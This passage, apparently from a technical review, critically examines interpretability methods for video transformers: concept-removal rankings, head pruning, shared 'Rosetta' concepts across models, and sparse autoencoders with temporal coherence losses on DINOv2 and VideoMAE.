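Removing any five concepts lowers accuracy greatly, and removing the top five lowers it only 1.5 to 3.8 points more than removing five random ones. Each of the 480 test videos accounts for about 0.2 points. After three concepts are removed from R3D, accuracy is 50.8% if they were the top concepts and 51.0% if they were random, a difference of one video. After two are removed, accuracy is higher without the top concepts (66.3%) than without random ones (64.4%). For I3D, adding a single random concept raises accuracy more than adding the top one.

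Ji and colleagues conclude that their method reveals which concepts a network focuses on and how much each contributes. The Kinetics results only weakly support this conclusion. The top concepts' advantage over random ones is clearest after five additions, at 2.7 to 5.4 points, but the tables have no error bars.

The ranking works better with the coarser settings on KTH, the dataset of low-resolution clips of walking and boxing. Adding the top two concepts to a blank video then gives 54.4% accuracy, compared with 43.9% for random ones and 34.1% for the lowest-ranked. The ranking may work less well on Kinetics because its videos are more cluttered and several concepts could offer the same clue.

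### Pruning heads for six classes

When Kowal and colleagues removed the least important concepts from VideoMAE, its accuracy on the target classes rose, even after they had removed as many as 70% of the concepts. They attribute the rise to the removal of concepts that are irrelevant to the class and only disturb the prediction.

They then applied CRIS to whole heads for six SSv2 classes in which something spills, such as "Spilling something onto something" and "Pouring something into something until it overflows". They ranked the heads on training videos and measured accuracy on validation videos. Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4% and reduced the computation per clip from 180.5 to 121.5 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations). Removing half reduced the computation to 91.1 GFLOPs, with an accuracy of 37.8%.

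A head that lowers accuracy on spills may be necessary for other actions in SSv2, such as folding or pushing something left. Pruning could also make the network predict "spilling" more often, which would help on videos of spills and cause errors on others. Results for six chosen classes can't rule out either possibility, so the gain doesn't show that the pruned network is better in general.

Yang and colleagues found such a trade-off when they removed the quarter of VideoMAE's heads that scored lowest on ten SSv2 actions. Accuracy on those actions rose by 6.1 points, but accuracy on nine activities with musical instruments fell by 5.2 points. The gain may be partly due to chance, since they describe only one fixed test set, with 280 videos for the ten actions, and no separate videos for ranking the heads.

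### Importance by layer

Kowal and colleagues also averaged the importance ranks of all concepts in each layer. In TCOW, layer 3 is by far the most important and the last layer the least. In VideoMAE, layers 6 and 12 are the most important. In both models, the first two layers matter less than the middle ones. Kowal and colleagues suggest that a tracker like TCOW relies mainly on the position and identity of objects, which early and middle layers provide, while naming an action requires finer distinctions in the final layers.

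An average can hide individual concepts that matter a lot. According to the project's poster, *VTCD*, VideoMAE's three most important concepts for one class are in layers 11, 8 and 4, none of which is among the two top layers. TCOW's are in layers 5, 9 and 3.

The most important layers also depend on the task. In a larger VideoMAE with 24 layers, Yang and colleagues found that average head importance peaked in the middle layers for the SSv2 actions and earlier for the musical instruments. Layer 6 is therefore important to VideoMAE for particular tasks, and the peak could move with a different set of labels.

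### Inputs the model never met

Setting tokens to zero creates activations that the network may never produce on a real video. Accuracy could fall because the zeros disrupt later layers, even if those layers don't use the concept. VideoMAE's training with hidden blocks doesn't solve this, because its encoder skips the hidden blocks during training, whereas CRIS puts zeros into the middle of the network.

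Results can depend heavily on what replaces the removed part of an input. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared ways of removing words from the input of language models. On a sentiment test, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower when word vectors were replaced with zeros than when words were replaced with the mask token, which was used in BERT's training. The paper proposes including inputs with missing parts in training, which made such inputs much less unfamiliar to the models. Doing this with an existing video transformer would mean changing the network one wanted to explain.

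*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which retrains the network after features are removed from its inputs. If the retrained network still does badly, the reason can't be that the reduced inputs are unfamiliar. But the new network may learn to use clues that the old one ignored, and *BASED-XAI* (2022) notes that researchers disagree about how to interpret such retrained models. ROAR can also miss redundant features, as in the example of A and B, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

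Other researchers replace the missing part with something more natural. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) filled the gaps in images with generated content, which made the images more plausible and improved three explanation methods. Inside a network, researchers can replace an activation with an average or with an activation from another video. Yang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and retrained only the final linear classifier, so that it could adapt to the change. This tests whether the task information is still easy to read from the network, which is slightly different from testing whether the original classifier needed the head.

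Combining real activations can also produce an unrealistic one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc.

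Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates pathways that are normally dormant. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that real networks have no ground truth for which interventions succeed for the right reason.

The objection is weaker for VTCD because removing concepts in random order also introduces zeros, yet does less damage than removing the concepts that CRIS ranks highest. Removing up to 70% of VideoMAE's concepts also raises accuracy, which shows that the network tolerates many zeros. But a concept could still rank highly only because it covers more tokens and removing it creates more zeros. A fairer control would remove random regions of the same size.

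Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that the outline of a mask can itself give a model information. In a video, a mask that follows a cup across a table hides the cup's colour, but the masked area moves along the same path as the cup. A later layer might still detect the direction of motion from the masked area, and the test would then underestimate how much the model relies on motion.

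### Needed for its look or for its movement

For the class "dropping something into something", the concept that CRIS ranks first in VideoMAE covers the object until the drop, then both the object and its container. Kowal and colleagues describe it as capturing the object and the dropping event. Its high rank shows that VideoMAE needs something in this region. This could be either the downward movement or the sight of an object above an open container, which is visible in a single frame. The ranking doesn't show which, because setting the tokens to zero removes both.

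Ranking heads by importance doesn't separate motion heads from appearance heads either. When Yang and colleagues removed the quarter of V-JEPA's heads that mattered most for the ten SSv2 actions, accuracy fell by 30.6 points on the musical instruments and by 31.1 points on telling whether an object moves left or right. Both tasks depend on these heads, even though a single frame will often show the instrument and it usually takes several frames to establish the direction.

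Even a network without access to motion could have concepts with high removal scores. For example, if a classifier used DINOv2's features from separate frames, hiding the cup in every frame would probably lower its accuracy on actions involving cups.

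## Which concepts appear at which depth, and which are shared between models

Removal scores identify the concepts a model depends on, but a person has to watch the videos to see what those concepts represent. Kowal and colleagues did this for the three top-ranked concepts in TCOW and in VideoMAE.

TCOW's top concept, in layer 5, follows the target object but also covers similar-looking objects in a similar part of the frame. Its second concept, in layer 9, follows the target through the whole video. Kowal and colleagues suggest that TCOW first identifies possible distractors and then uses this information to stay on the right object. The order of the layers is consistent with this, but they didn't test whether the layer-9 concept depends on the layer-5 one, for example by hiding the layer-5 concept and checking whether the layer-9 region moved onto similar objects.

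VideoMAE's top concept for "dropping something into something" is in layer 11 and covers the object and, after the drop, its container. The second, in layer 8, covers the container but not the object inside it, so the region looks like a ring. Kowal and colleagues think these two concepts help the model distinguish "into" from "behind" and "in front of". That is plausible, although a single frame from the end of the clip may also show whether the object is inside the container.

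The third concept in each model is a fixed region of the frame, at the upper left in TCOW (layer 3) and in the centre in VideoMAE (layer 4).

### Matching concepts by their regions

To find out whether other models have the same concepts, Kowal and colleagues look for Rosetta concepts, whose regions coincide in several models. If $B^1, \dots, B^D$ are the sets of tokens that one concept from each of $D$ models covers in the same videos, the overlap score is

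$$R = \frac{|B^1 \cap \dots \cap B^D|}{|B^1 \cup \dots \cup B^D|},$$

the number of tokens in all the regions divided by the number in at least one. Suppose a cup covers four tokens at each of eight time steps, and four models have these concepts:

| Model | What the concept covers | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | The cup | 32 |
| B | The cup and 32 tokens of the hand | 64 |
| C | The cup and 32 tokens of the table | 64 |
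| D | The cup, in the first four time steps only | 16 |

All four regions contain the cup in the first four time steps, which is 16 tokens. Together they cover 32 + 32 + 32 = 96 tokens, so the score is 16/96, or about 0.167.

If each of four models had 1,000 concepts, there would be a trillion ways to pick one from each, too many to score in a reasonable time. Kowal and colleagues therefore keep only the 15% of concepts with the highest importance scores in each model, which would leave 150 per model and about 500 million combinations. They then compare pairs first, which requires only 135,000 scores in this example, and drop concepts that never overlap with another by more than 0.15. They compare the remaining concepts across three models and then across all four.

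The overlap filter discards no good matches. Adding another region can only shrink the intersection or enlarge the union, so a four-way score is never higher than that of any pair within it. The importance filter can discard good matches, because a concept that all four models share may have low importance in one of them.

### Four models and two actions

Kowal and colleagues compared four models: TCOW, InternVideo and two versions of VideoMAE, one trained to classify SSv2 actions and one trained only to fill in hidden blocks. They used two SSv2 classes chosen for their movement, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something". They found 40 concept matches across all four models, with an average score of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all four-way combinations.

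The project page, *VTCD*, gives the layers for four of the shared concepts from the rolling class:

| Shared concept | TCOW | VideoMAE, supervised | VideoMAE, self-supervised | InternVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, first example | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Position, second example | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Object tracking, first example | 9 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Object tracking, second example | 4 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

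Within each model, both position concepts appear in earlier layers than both tracking concepts, but the depths vary a lot between models. The second tracking concept is in layer 4 of TCOW and layer 10 of InternVideo, and InternVideo has a position concept as late as layer 7.

Kowal and colleagues describe a general pattern across all the concepts matched between two, three or four models. Early layers divide the clip by place, by time or by both. In the middle layers, all four models track individual objects, and all except TCOW have concepts for hands. TCOW probably lacks them because it was trained on simulated videos of objects. Deeper layers have concepts related to events. Three models pick out a container before something falls into it, and two track an object together with the hand holding it until the hand lets go.

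InternVideo is the exception in the deep layers, and Kowal and colleagues attribute this to its training mainly on still images. They were more surprised to find event concepts in VideoMAE, because this self-supervised model was not trained to recognise actions or containers.

TCOW shows a similar progression when it tracks a hidden object. The project page shows concepts for fixed positions in layer 3, collisions in layer 7, a container with the object inside it in layer 10, and the object's path through occlusion in layer 12. Following a hidden object requires information from other frames, so the layer-12 concept is better evidence for temporal information than a region that follows a visible cup. But it doesn't show that TCOW represents motion, because TCOW could track the object by storing where it disappeared and then following the container.

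The concepts shared by all four models mostly represent positions and tracked objects, which don't require information about motion. The event concepts are more likely to concern motion, but only two or three of the models share them. Even so, a container "before the drop" may be recognisable from a single frame, as a bowl under a hand.

### How strong is the case for universality?

Most of the gap between 17.1% and 0.6% comes from the filter. Every match had to score above 15%, so the average had to be above 15% too. Since the average was only 17.1%, most matches barely passed. The cup example scored almost as high, although one model's concept included the hand, another's included the table, and a third's stopped covering the cup halfway through.

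Any single match is still very unlikely to arise by chance. If four unrelated regions each cover a quarter of a clip, their expected overlap is about 0.6%. But the search compares an enormous number of combinations, so some may pass by luck. It would help to know how many pass when there is nothing to find, which Kowal and colleagues could have estimated by pairing one model's regions with another model's regions from different videos. This would break up matches that follow objects, but not matches between fixed regions, which cover the same place in every video.

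Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used a shuffled baseline of this kind for 162 image models. They described each model by which of 22,248 object photographs it represents as similar, split these similarities into 50 dimensions, and checked how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. After correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated runs on the same model typically reached about 0.84. Untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement came from training. VTCD's comparison does not include an untrained network, which would be most useful for checking its position concepts, because every token carries a code for its place before the first layer.

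The count of 40 may also overstate how much the models share, because each combination of duplicate heads counts as a separate match. If two heads in each of three models and five heads in the fourth tracked the same cup, they would produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 matches from one shared concept.

The choice of models and videos also limits the result. Each experiment used only 30 videos, and the two classes of videos, both showing hands moving objects, can't represent everything a video model does. The two versions of VideoMAE have the same architecture and training videos, so they are hardly independent. Kowal and colleagues also manually marked the most prominent object in each SSv2 clip for TCOW to track. When TCOW's region matches an object concept in another model, part of the agreement may come from that mark.

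A more basic problem is that all four models process the same videos, so different concepts can cover the same regions. Suppose a red cup rolls across a table. One model's concept could respond to red, another's to cups and a third's to rolling, and all three would cover the same tokens. The overlap score would be perfect even though only one of the concepts concerns motion. Overlap shows that the models divide a clip in similar ways, but it doesn't establish Kowal and colleagues' stronger claim that the matched concepts represent the same information.

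### Shared neurons in image models

The idea comes from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which compared neurons in eight image models. Three of the models generate images, and the rest either classify images or learned without labels. The method measures the correlation between two neurons' activations across all positions in 1,600 generated images. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five closest matches, and it merges duplicate neurons. About 50 concepts typically remain, including object parts, outlines and colours.

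VTCD doesn't merge duplicates, and its overlap score ignores how strongly a region activates. But it can find concepts spread over many neurons. Kowal and colleagues developed it partly because single neurons can't explain everything in a model's representation.

Correlation has a weakness similar to that of overlap. In a photograph of a dog with its mouth closed, neurons in two models responded where the tongue would normally be. *Rosetta Neurons* presents this as a possible spurious match, in which both models respond to what usually surrounds a tongue. If so, agreement between the models didn't reveal the mistake because both had learned the same association.

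The image generators can help check whether a neuron's concept has been named correctly. The original examples for one shared neuron were also consistent with "hat", but images optimised to activate it showed that it responded to red. Lowering another neuron's activation and searching for an image that matched the change removed the beer from a glass. VTCD's comparison includes no generator, so it has no equivalent way to produce a clip in which the cup is still present but no longer rolling.

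*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extended the search for Rosetta neurons to language and image models of several sizes, but not to video models.

### One dictionary for several models

More recent work on images learns shared concepts directly instead of matching them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for three image models together: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images with text) and a standard image classifier. At each training step, they pick one model $i$ at random, turn its activations into a sparse code, and use that code to reconstruct the activations of all three models:

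$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F .$$

$A^{(j)}$ holds model $j$'s activations, $\Psi^{(i)}$ computes the code from model $i$, and $D^{(j)}$ is the dictionary for model $j$. The code from one model must contain enough information to rebuild another model's activations, which is a stricter requirement than matching regions.

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts were active about equally often in all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a concept was active on the same image patches in all three, since equal frequency doesn't guarantee this. On average, 27% of a concept's activations in DINOv2 coincided with activations in both other models, compared with 33% in the classifier and 34% in SigLIP. For roughly the first 100 concepts, the figure was 50–80%. Some concepts, such as lines converging towards a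 vanishing point, appeared only in DINOv2.

Thasarathan and colleagues then compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained on each model alone. Only 23% of the concepts had a reasonably close match for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the classifier. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. But separately trained dictionaries also differ from one another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that only about 29% of features had a close match when an autoencoder was retrained on the same vision model from a different random start. That test used a stricter threshold, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but low overlap could partly reflect the randomness of training.

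The two image studies also differ on whether shared concepts are more important. Thasarathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between how often the models activate a concept together and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. The correlation rose to 0.89 among concepts that were often active together. This is partly because a concept that is active more often tends to score higher on both measures. Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between a dimension's universality and its contribution to a model's similarity structure. VTCD measures importance by removing concepts, which neither study does. But if the second result also held for video, keeping only the most important 15% of concepts would discard most of the shared ones.

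Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the universal autoencoder gives each concept the same number in every model but still a separate vector in each. They instead project all the models' activations into a common space and learn one shared dictionary, plus a private one for each model. The shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variation in the activations, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. It also worked on CLIP, an image-text model left out of training. But the training rewards models for using the same shared entries, so some of the agreement comes from the method.

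Nobody appears to have repeated the four-model Rosetta comparison on newer video models, or to have trained a shared dictionary for several of them. Li and colleagues test VideoMAE, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer separately for temporal features, but don't match features between models. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) compares the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families with a video generator, but it probes for known quantities instead of discovering concepts.

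A shared dictionary for DINOv2 and a video transformer would help separate motion concepts from static ones. DINOv2 can't represent motion, so any concept the two models fully shared would have to be static. The concepts found only in the video model would include any motion concepts, along with static ones that DINOv2 hadn't learned.

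## Sparse dictionaries and the loss of continuity between frames

VTCD joins neighbouring tokens into tubelets before it looks for concepts, so its concepts extend over time. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network behind the shared image dictionaries, treats every token separately. A concept therefore lasts from one frame to the next only if the autoencoder selects it again in each frame, which it often fails to do on video.

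### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first systematic study of sparse autoencoders on video features appeared in 2026. The researchers used DINOv2 and VideoMAE with clips from SSv2 and Kinetics-400. They based their main comparison on DINOv2's features for 10,000 SSv2 clips.

Each token is a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. The autoencoder gives it 6,144 scores, one for each entry in a learned dictionary, sets all but the 64 largest scores to zero, and adds up the remaining entries in proportion to their scores:

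$$a = Wx + b, \qquad z = \mathrm{TopK}_{64}(a), \qquad \hat x = Dz + c .$$

The matrix $W$ and offset $b$ form the encoder, and the matrix $D$ and offset $c$ form the decoder. Each column of $D$ is one dictionary entry, a direction in the same 768-dimensional space as the token. The list $z$ is the token's code. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to reduce the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$ over many tokens.

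The limit of 64 pushes the autoencoder to learn entries that recur in many tokens. Without it, the autoencoder could copy the 768 numbers exactly, and the entries wouldn't have to mean anything. The dictionary has eight times as many entries as the token has dimensions because a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few occur at the same token.

The usual measure of success is explained variance,

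$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average token. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average.

Some entries may never be among the top 64, and an entry that is never active gets no correction from the reconstruction error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a remedy in which up to 512 dead entries at a time are trained to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. An entry counts as dead after being inactive for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. None of the autoencoders in the main video comparison had dead entries.

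### Several concepts at one token

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that clustering and sparse autoencoders solve versions of the same problem. Both approximate a table of activations $A$ by a product $ZD^\top$, with one row of $Z$ for each token. In k-means, each row contains a single 1, so a token belongs to one cluster and its reconstruction is that cluster's centre. In a sparse autoencoder, a row can have up to 64 non-zero values of different sizes.

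A token over the sliding cup could therefore activate one entry for cups, another for red and a third for a nearby hand. Each entry would have its own outline in the video, so the cup entry might cover four patches and the red entry two of them, whereas VTCD gives everything inside a tubelet the same outline. If the network also encodes rightward movement at those tokens, another entry could represent it separately from the cup's appearance. But the training does not favour such an entry over several entries that each represent a different position.

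### A cup that comes and goes

The video researchers measured continuity with lag-1 autocorrelation, which compares a series with itself one step later. For a feature with activations $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and mean $\bar z$, the usual formula is

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (z_t - \bar z)(z_{t+1} - \bar z)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (z_t - \bar z)^2}.$$

A feature that is on for four frames and then off for four scores 0.625. One that alternates between on and off for eight frames scores −0.875.

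DINOv2's raw features had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.435. Encoding them with a standard sparse autoencoder reduced it to 0.277, a loss of 36%. The researchers attribute the loss to the hard cut-off at 64 entries, since a tiny change in the input can alter which entries are kept.

Suppose an autoencoder keeps only two entries per token. The hand's score is far ahead in every frame, while the cup and the table compete for second place:

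| Frame | Hand | Cup | Table | Entries kept | Cup's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.55 | Hand, cup | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.56 | Hand, table | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.53 | Hand, cup | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.54 | Hand, table | 0 |

The cup's score declines smoothly by 0.01 per frame and has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.25. Once the cut-off is applied, its activation switches on and off, with an autocorrelation of −0.74. The cup therefore seems to vanish twice during the clip, although the scene and the network's representation of it change little.

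To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the cut-off with softer rules that shrink small scores gradually. With the softest setting, a linear probe for the action did slightly better than on raw features (19.8% against 17.4%). But the explained variance was −0.32, worse than always predicting the average token, while a comparable autoencoder with the hard cut-off reached 0.309. So the softer rules aren't a usable replacement yet.

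The flicker may have a second cause. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs et al., 2026) argues that many concepts are not single directions but small curved regions of activation space, typically with two to four dimensions. In tests on artificial data built from known regions of this kind, a TopK autoencoder split each region among several entries. The entry that best matched a region recovered only about 53% of its variation, compared with 93–97% for autoencoders that select whole blocks of directions. The paper's experiments on real networks used image models. If the same is true of video, a cup that turns as it slides could activate one entry after another. This would also lower the autocorrelation, but unlike random swaps, the sequence of entries would carry information about the movement.

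### Smoothing and contrastive training

The simplest remedy is to smooth the codes after training, for example by mixing each frame's code with the ones before it:

$$\tilde z_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde z_{t-1}.$$

With smoothing at $\alpha = 0.3$, the probe's accuracy on SSv2 actions fell from 19.1% to 7.1%. Two other versions of smoothing gave 7.8% and 8.2%. The figures hardly support the researchers' claim that these fixes improve coherence by construction. The highest lag-1 autocorrelation of the three was 0.280, almost the same as without smoothing, and the others were 0.210 and 0.150. Smoothing normally raises autocorrelation, so these results are odd and are weak evidence of how well a better-tuned filter would work.

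The researchers had more success when they changed the training. They added a contrastive loss, similar to one that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, developed for language models. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, the main term has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\!\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\!\big(s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})/\tau\big)},$$

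where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. Bhalla and colleagues leave out $\tau$ and add a mirrored term that compares in the other direction. The full training loss is the reconstruction error plus $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$, so a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on continuity.

The loss falls as a token's code becomes more similar to its own predecessor's (the numerator) and rises as it becomes more similar to the predecessors' codes in other pairs (the denominator). With two pairs and $\tau = 0.2$, a token with similarity 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other contributes 0.018 to the loss. If both similarities are 0.9, it contributes 0.69. Giving every token the same code therefore keeps the loss high.

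In a language model, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the difference between neighbouring tokens' codes. Probe scores for a text's subject matter fell by 0.07, and scores for recognising which passage a token came from fell by 0.10.

The video researchers tested several ways of choosing pairs of tokens. The "temporal" version pairs tokens at the same place in consecutive frames. The "separate" version adds another loss for neighbouring patches within a frame, and the "raster" version applies a single loss to neighbours in both space and time.

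They also combined the losses with Matryoshka dictionaries, named after the Russian dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several nested dictionaries at once, each of which must reconstruct the token using only its own entries. With two levels, where the smaller dictionary has the first $h$ entries, the reconstruction loss is

$$\lVert x - D_{1:h}\,z_{1:h} - c\rVert^2 + \lVert x - Dz - c\rVert^2 .$$

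The first $h$ entries have to capture the broad content of a token, and the rest can represent details. In the video study, the smaller dictionary had 1,228 of the 6,144 entries, and a probe using only these reached 19.6% accuracy.

### The price of continuity

The researchers tried 29 settings on DINOv2. The table shows the ones they chose as balanced and one they tuned for coherence.

| Features | Explained variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Probe accuracy |
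|---|---|---|---|
| Raw DINOv2 | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Separate | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Temporal with Matryoshka | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

Autoencoders whose concepts are more continuous between frames generally reconstruct the activations less accurately. The version tuned for coherence has the highest autocorrelation, but it leaves out almost 72% of the variation in DINOv2's activations. The standard autoencoder also leaves out more than half, so even its concepts describe only part of what the network computes.

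The version tuned for coherence is also steadier than the raw DINOv2 features (0.462 against 0.435). Recovering DINOv2's own continuity would not explain the higher score, so the extra steadiness comes from the training reward. Some of the changes between frames that the autoencoder leaves out may be real.

The differences in accuracy are small. With 2,000 of the 10,000 clips held out for testing, an accuracy of 20% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the temporal loss's gain of 1.1 points would be weak evidence by itself. A similar gain with 20,000 clips (from 21.9% to 22.8%) makes it more credible. The highest accuracy with 10,000 clips, 21.3%, came from the "separate" loss with a large weight. Because this was the best of many settings, its accuracy would probably be slightly lower on new clips.

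### Does steadiness favour static content?

The temporal loss relies on the same place in the frame showing roughly the same thing one frame later. But if a moving cup leaves a patch between two frames, the loss pairs a token over the cup with a token over the table and rewards the autoencoder for giving them similar codes. The pairs are correct for the stationary background, so the loss works best for the parts of a clip that don't move.

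Camera motion makes the problem worse because it shifts the whole picture. Cameras move more in Kinetics clips than in SSv2, which was mostly filmed with a stationary camera, and the researchers think this explains why the temporal loss helps less on Kinetics. There, the standard autoencoder lowered DINOv2's probe accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and the temporal loss raised it to only 30.5%. That gain of 2.2 points is still twice the gain on SSv2. Bad pairs may explain why the temporal loss didn't close the gap on Kinetics, but the original 5-point drop must have another cause.

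Following each object with optical flow, an estimate of how every pixel moves, would give better pairs. A feature for steady rightward movement could then be rewarded too, since it would stay active while the cup slides. Features for brief events would still be at a disadvantage. A hand's release of a cup may last a frame or two, and a feature that marks it correctly has to switch on and off.

Results for language support the same conclusion. Bhalla and colleagues apply the contrastive loss to only 20% of the features because they assume that a passage's subject stays constant while grammar changes from word to word. When they raised the share to 50%, the score of the probe that identifies a token's passage rose by 0.09, but the score of the probe for parts of speech fell by 0.08. Rewarding continuity in more of the dictionary helped with slow-changing content, which in a video would most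 obviously be colour and shape, at the expense of fast-changing content.

The comparison between DINOv2 and VideoMAE also fits this interpretation. The temporal loss raised accuracy for DINOv2 but left VideoMAE's almost unchanged. The researchers attribute this to VideoMAE already having coherent features because it learned from video. Its tokens can draw on all the other frames, so tokens at the same place in neighbouring frames share much of their context before the autoencoder processes them. DINOv2's gain probably comes from more consistent descriptions of static content. Li and colleagues point out that DINOv2 can't represent motion, so its tokens have no motion features for the loss to uncover.

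Sparse coding itself did raise VideoMAE's SSv2 accuracy from 29.2% to 32.4%. Neither gain is good evidence about motion, because the TimeSformer without attention across time scored higher on SSv2 than any of these probes.

### Removing features and freezing the dictionary

To find out which features the probe relies on, the researchers trained it, set the features with the largest weights to zero, and tested it again without retraining. They also removed random features for comparison. The table lists the accuracy in percent, first with the top features removed and then with random features removed instead.

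| Features removed | Standard | Temporal | Raster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| 10 | 18.1 / 19.2 | 10.9 / 20.4 | 17.8 / 19.3 |
| 50 | 16.3 / 19.2 | 13.4 / 20.1 | 13.3 / 19.3 |
| 100 | 17.4 / 19.2 | 16.1 / 19.9 | 12.8 / 18.5 |
| 500 | 17.3 / 18.7 | 14.1 / 17.4 | 8.5 / 14.9 |

After training with the temporal loss, removing ten features lowers the probe's score by 9.3 points. The researchers conclude that this training concentrates the probe's predictive signal in a few identifiable features. They suggest that it creates "anchor" features, which stay active across frames and receive large weights in the probe.

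However, removing 100 features, including those ten, leaves accuracy at 16.1%, compared with 10.9% after removing only the ten. Accuracy couldn't recover like this if the ten held most of the information about the action. The researchers attribute the recovery to the balance between positive and negative weights in the probe. Removing ten large terms upsets this balance, and removing more partly restores it. So the 9.3-point drop shows how much this particular probe depends on the ten features. A probe retrained without them might recover much of the same information from other features.

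These removals change only the probe's input, so they can't show whether DINOv2 or VideoMAE itself relies on the features. CRIS, by contrast, masks activations inside the network.

In another control, the researchers fixed the decoder's entries at random values and trained only the encoder. Probe accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a fully trained autoencoder, although the trained decoder reconstructed the features much better, with an explained variance of 0.910 against 0.578 when they averaged the features over each clip. They take the similar accuracies to mean that the encoder finds information about the action whatever the decoder does. A good probe score is therefore not evidence that the dictionary's entries correspond to the network's concepts.

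In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in language models. Autoencoders with frozen or nearly frozen random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probes that use only a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model.

Explained variance can mislead as well. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, which the video study used, recovered only 43%. Almost all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common. In a video dataset, static content such as hands and tables is present in most frames, while a falling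 object may appear in a few frames of a few clips. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct the activations well without having an entry for falling.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Fel and colleagues, in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how much a dictionary changes when training begins from different random numbers. They matched the entries of two dictionaries one to one in the best possible way and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs:

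$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

For TopK autoencoders trained on DINOv2's features for still images, the cosine similarity between matched dictionary entries from different training runs averaged 0.542. As a first approximation, the researchers take a value near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive a rerun and half are new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every entry had shifted by 60 degrees and none had survived intact.

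Convex NMF, the method behind VTCD's clusters, scored 0.933 in the same comparison but explained only 55% of the variance, against 90% for TopK. Fel and colleagues wanted the stability of the first with the accuracy of the second, so they took a constraint from archetypal analysis, a method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994. In an archetypal autoencoder, every dictionary entry has to be a weighted average of real activations, as in convex NMF:

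$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

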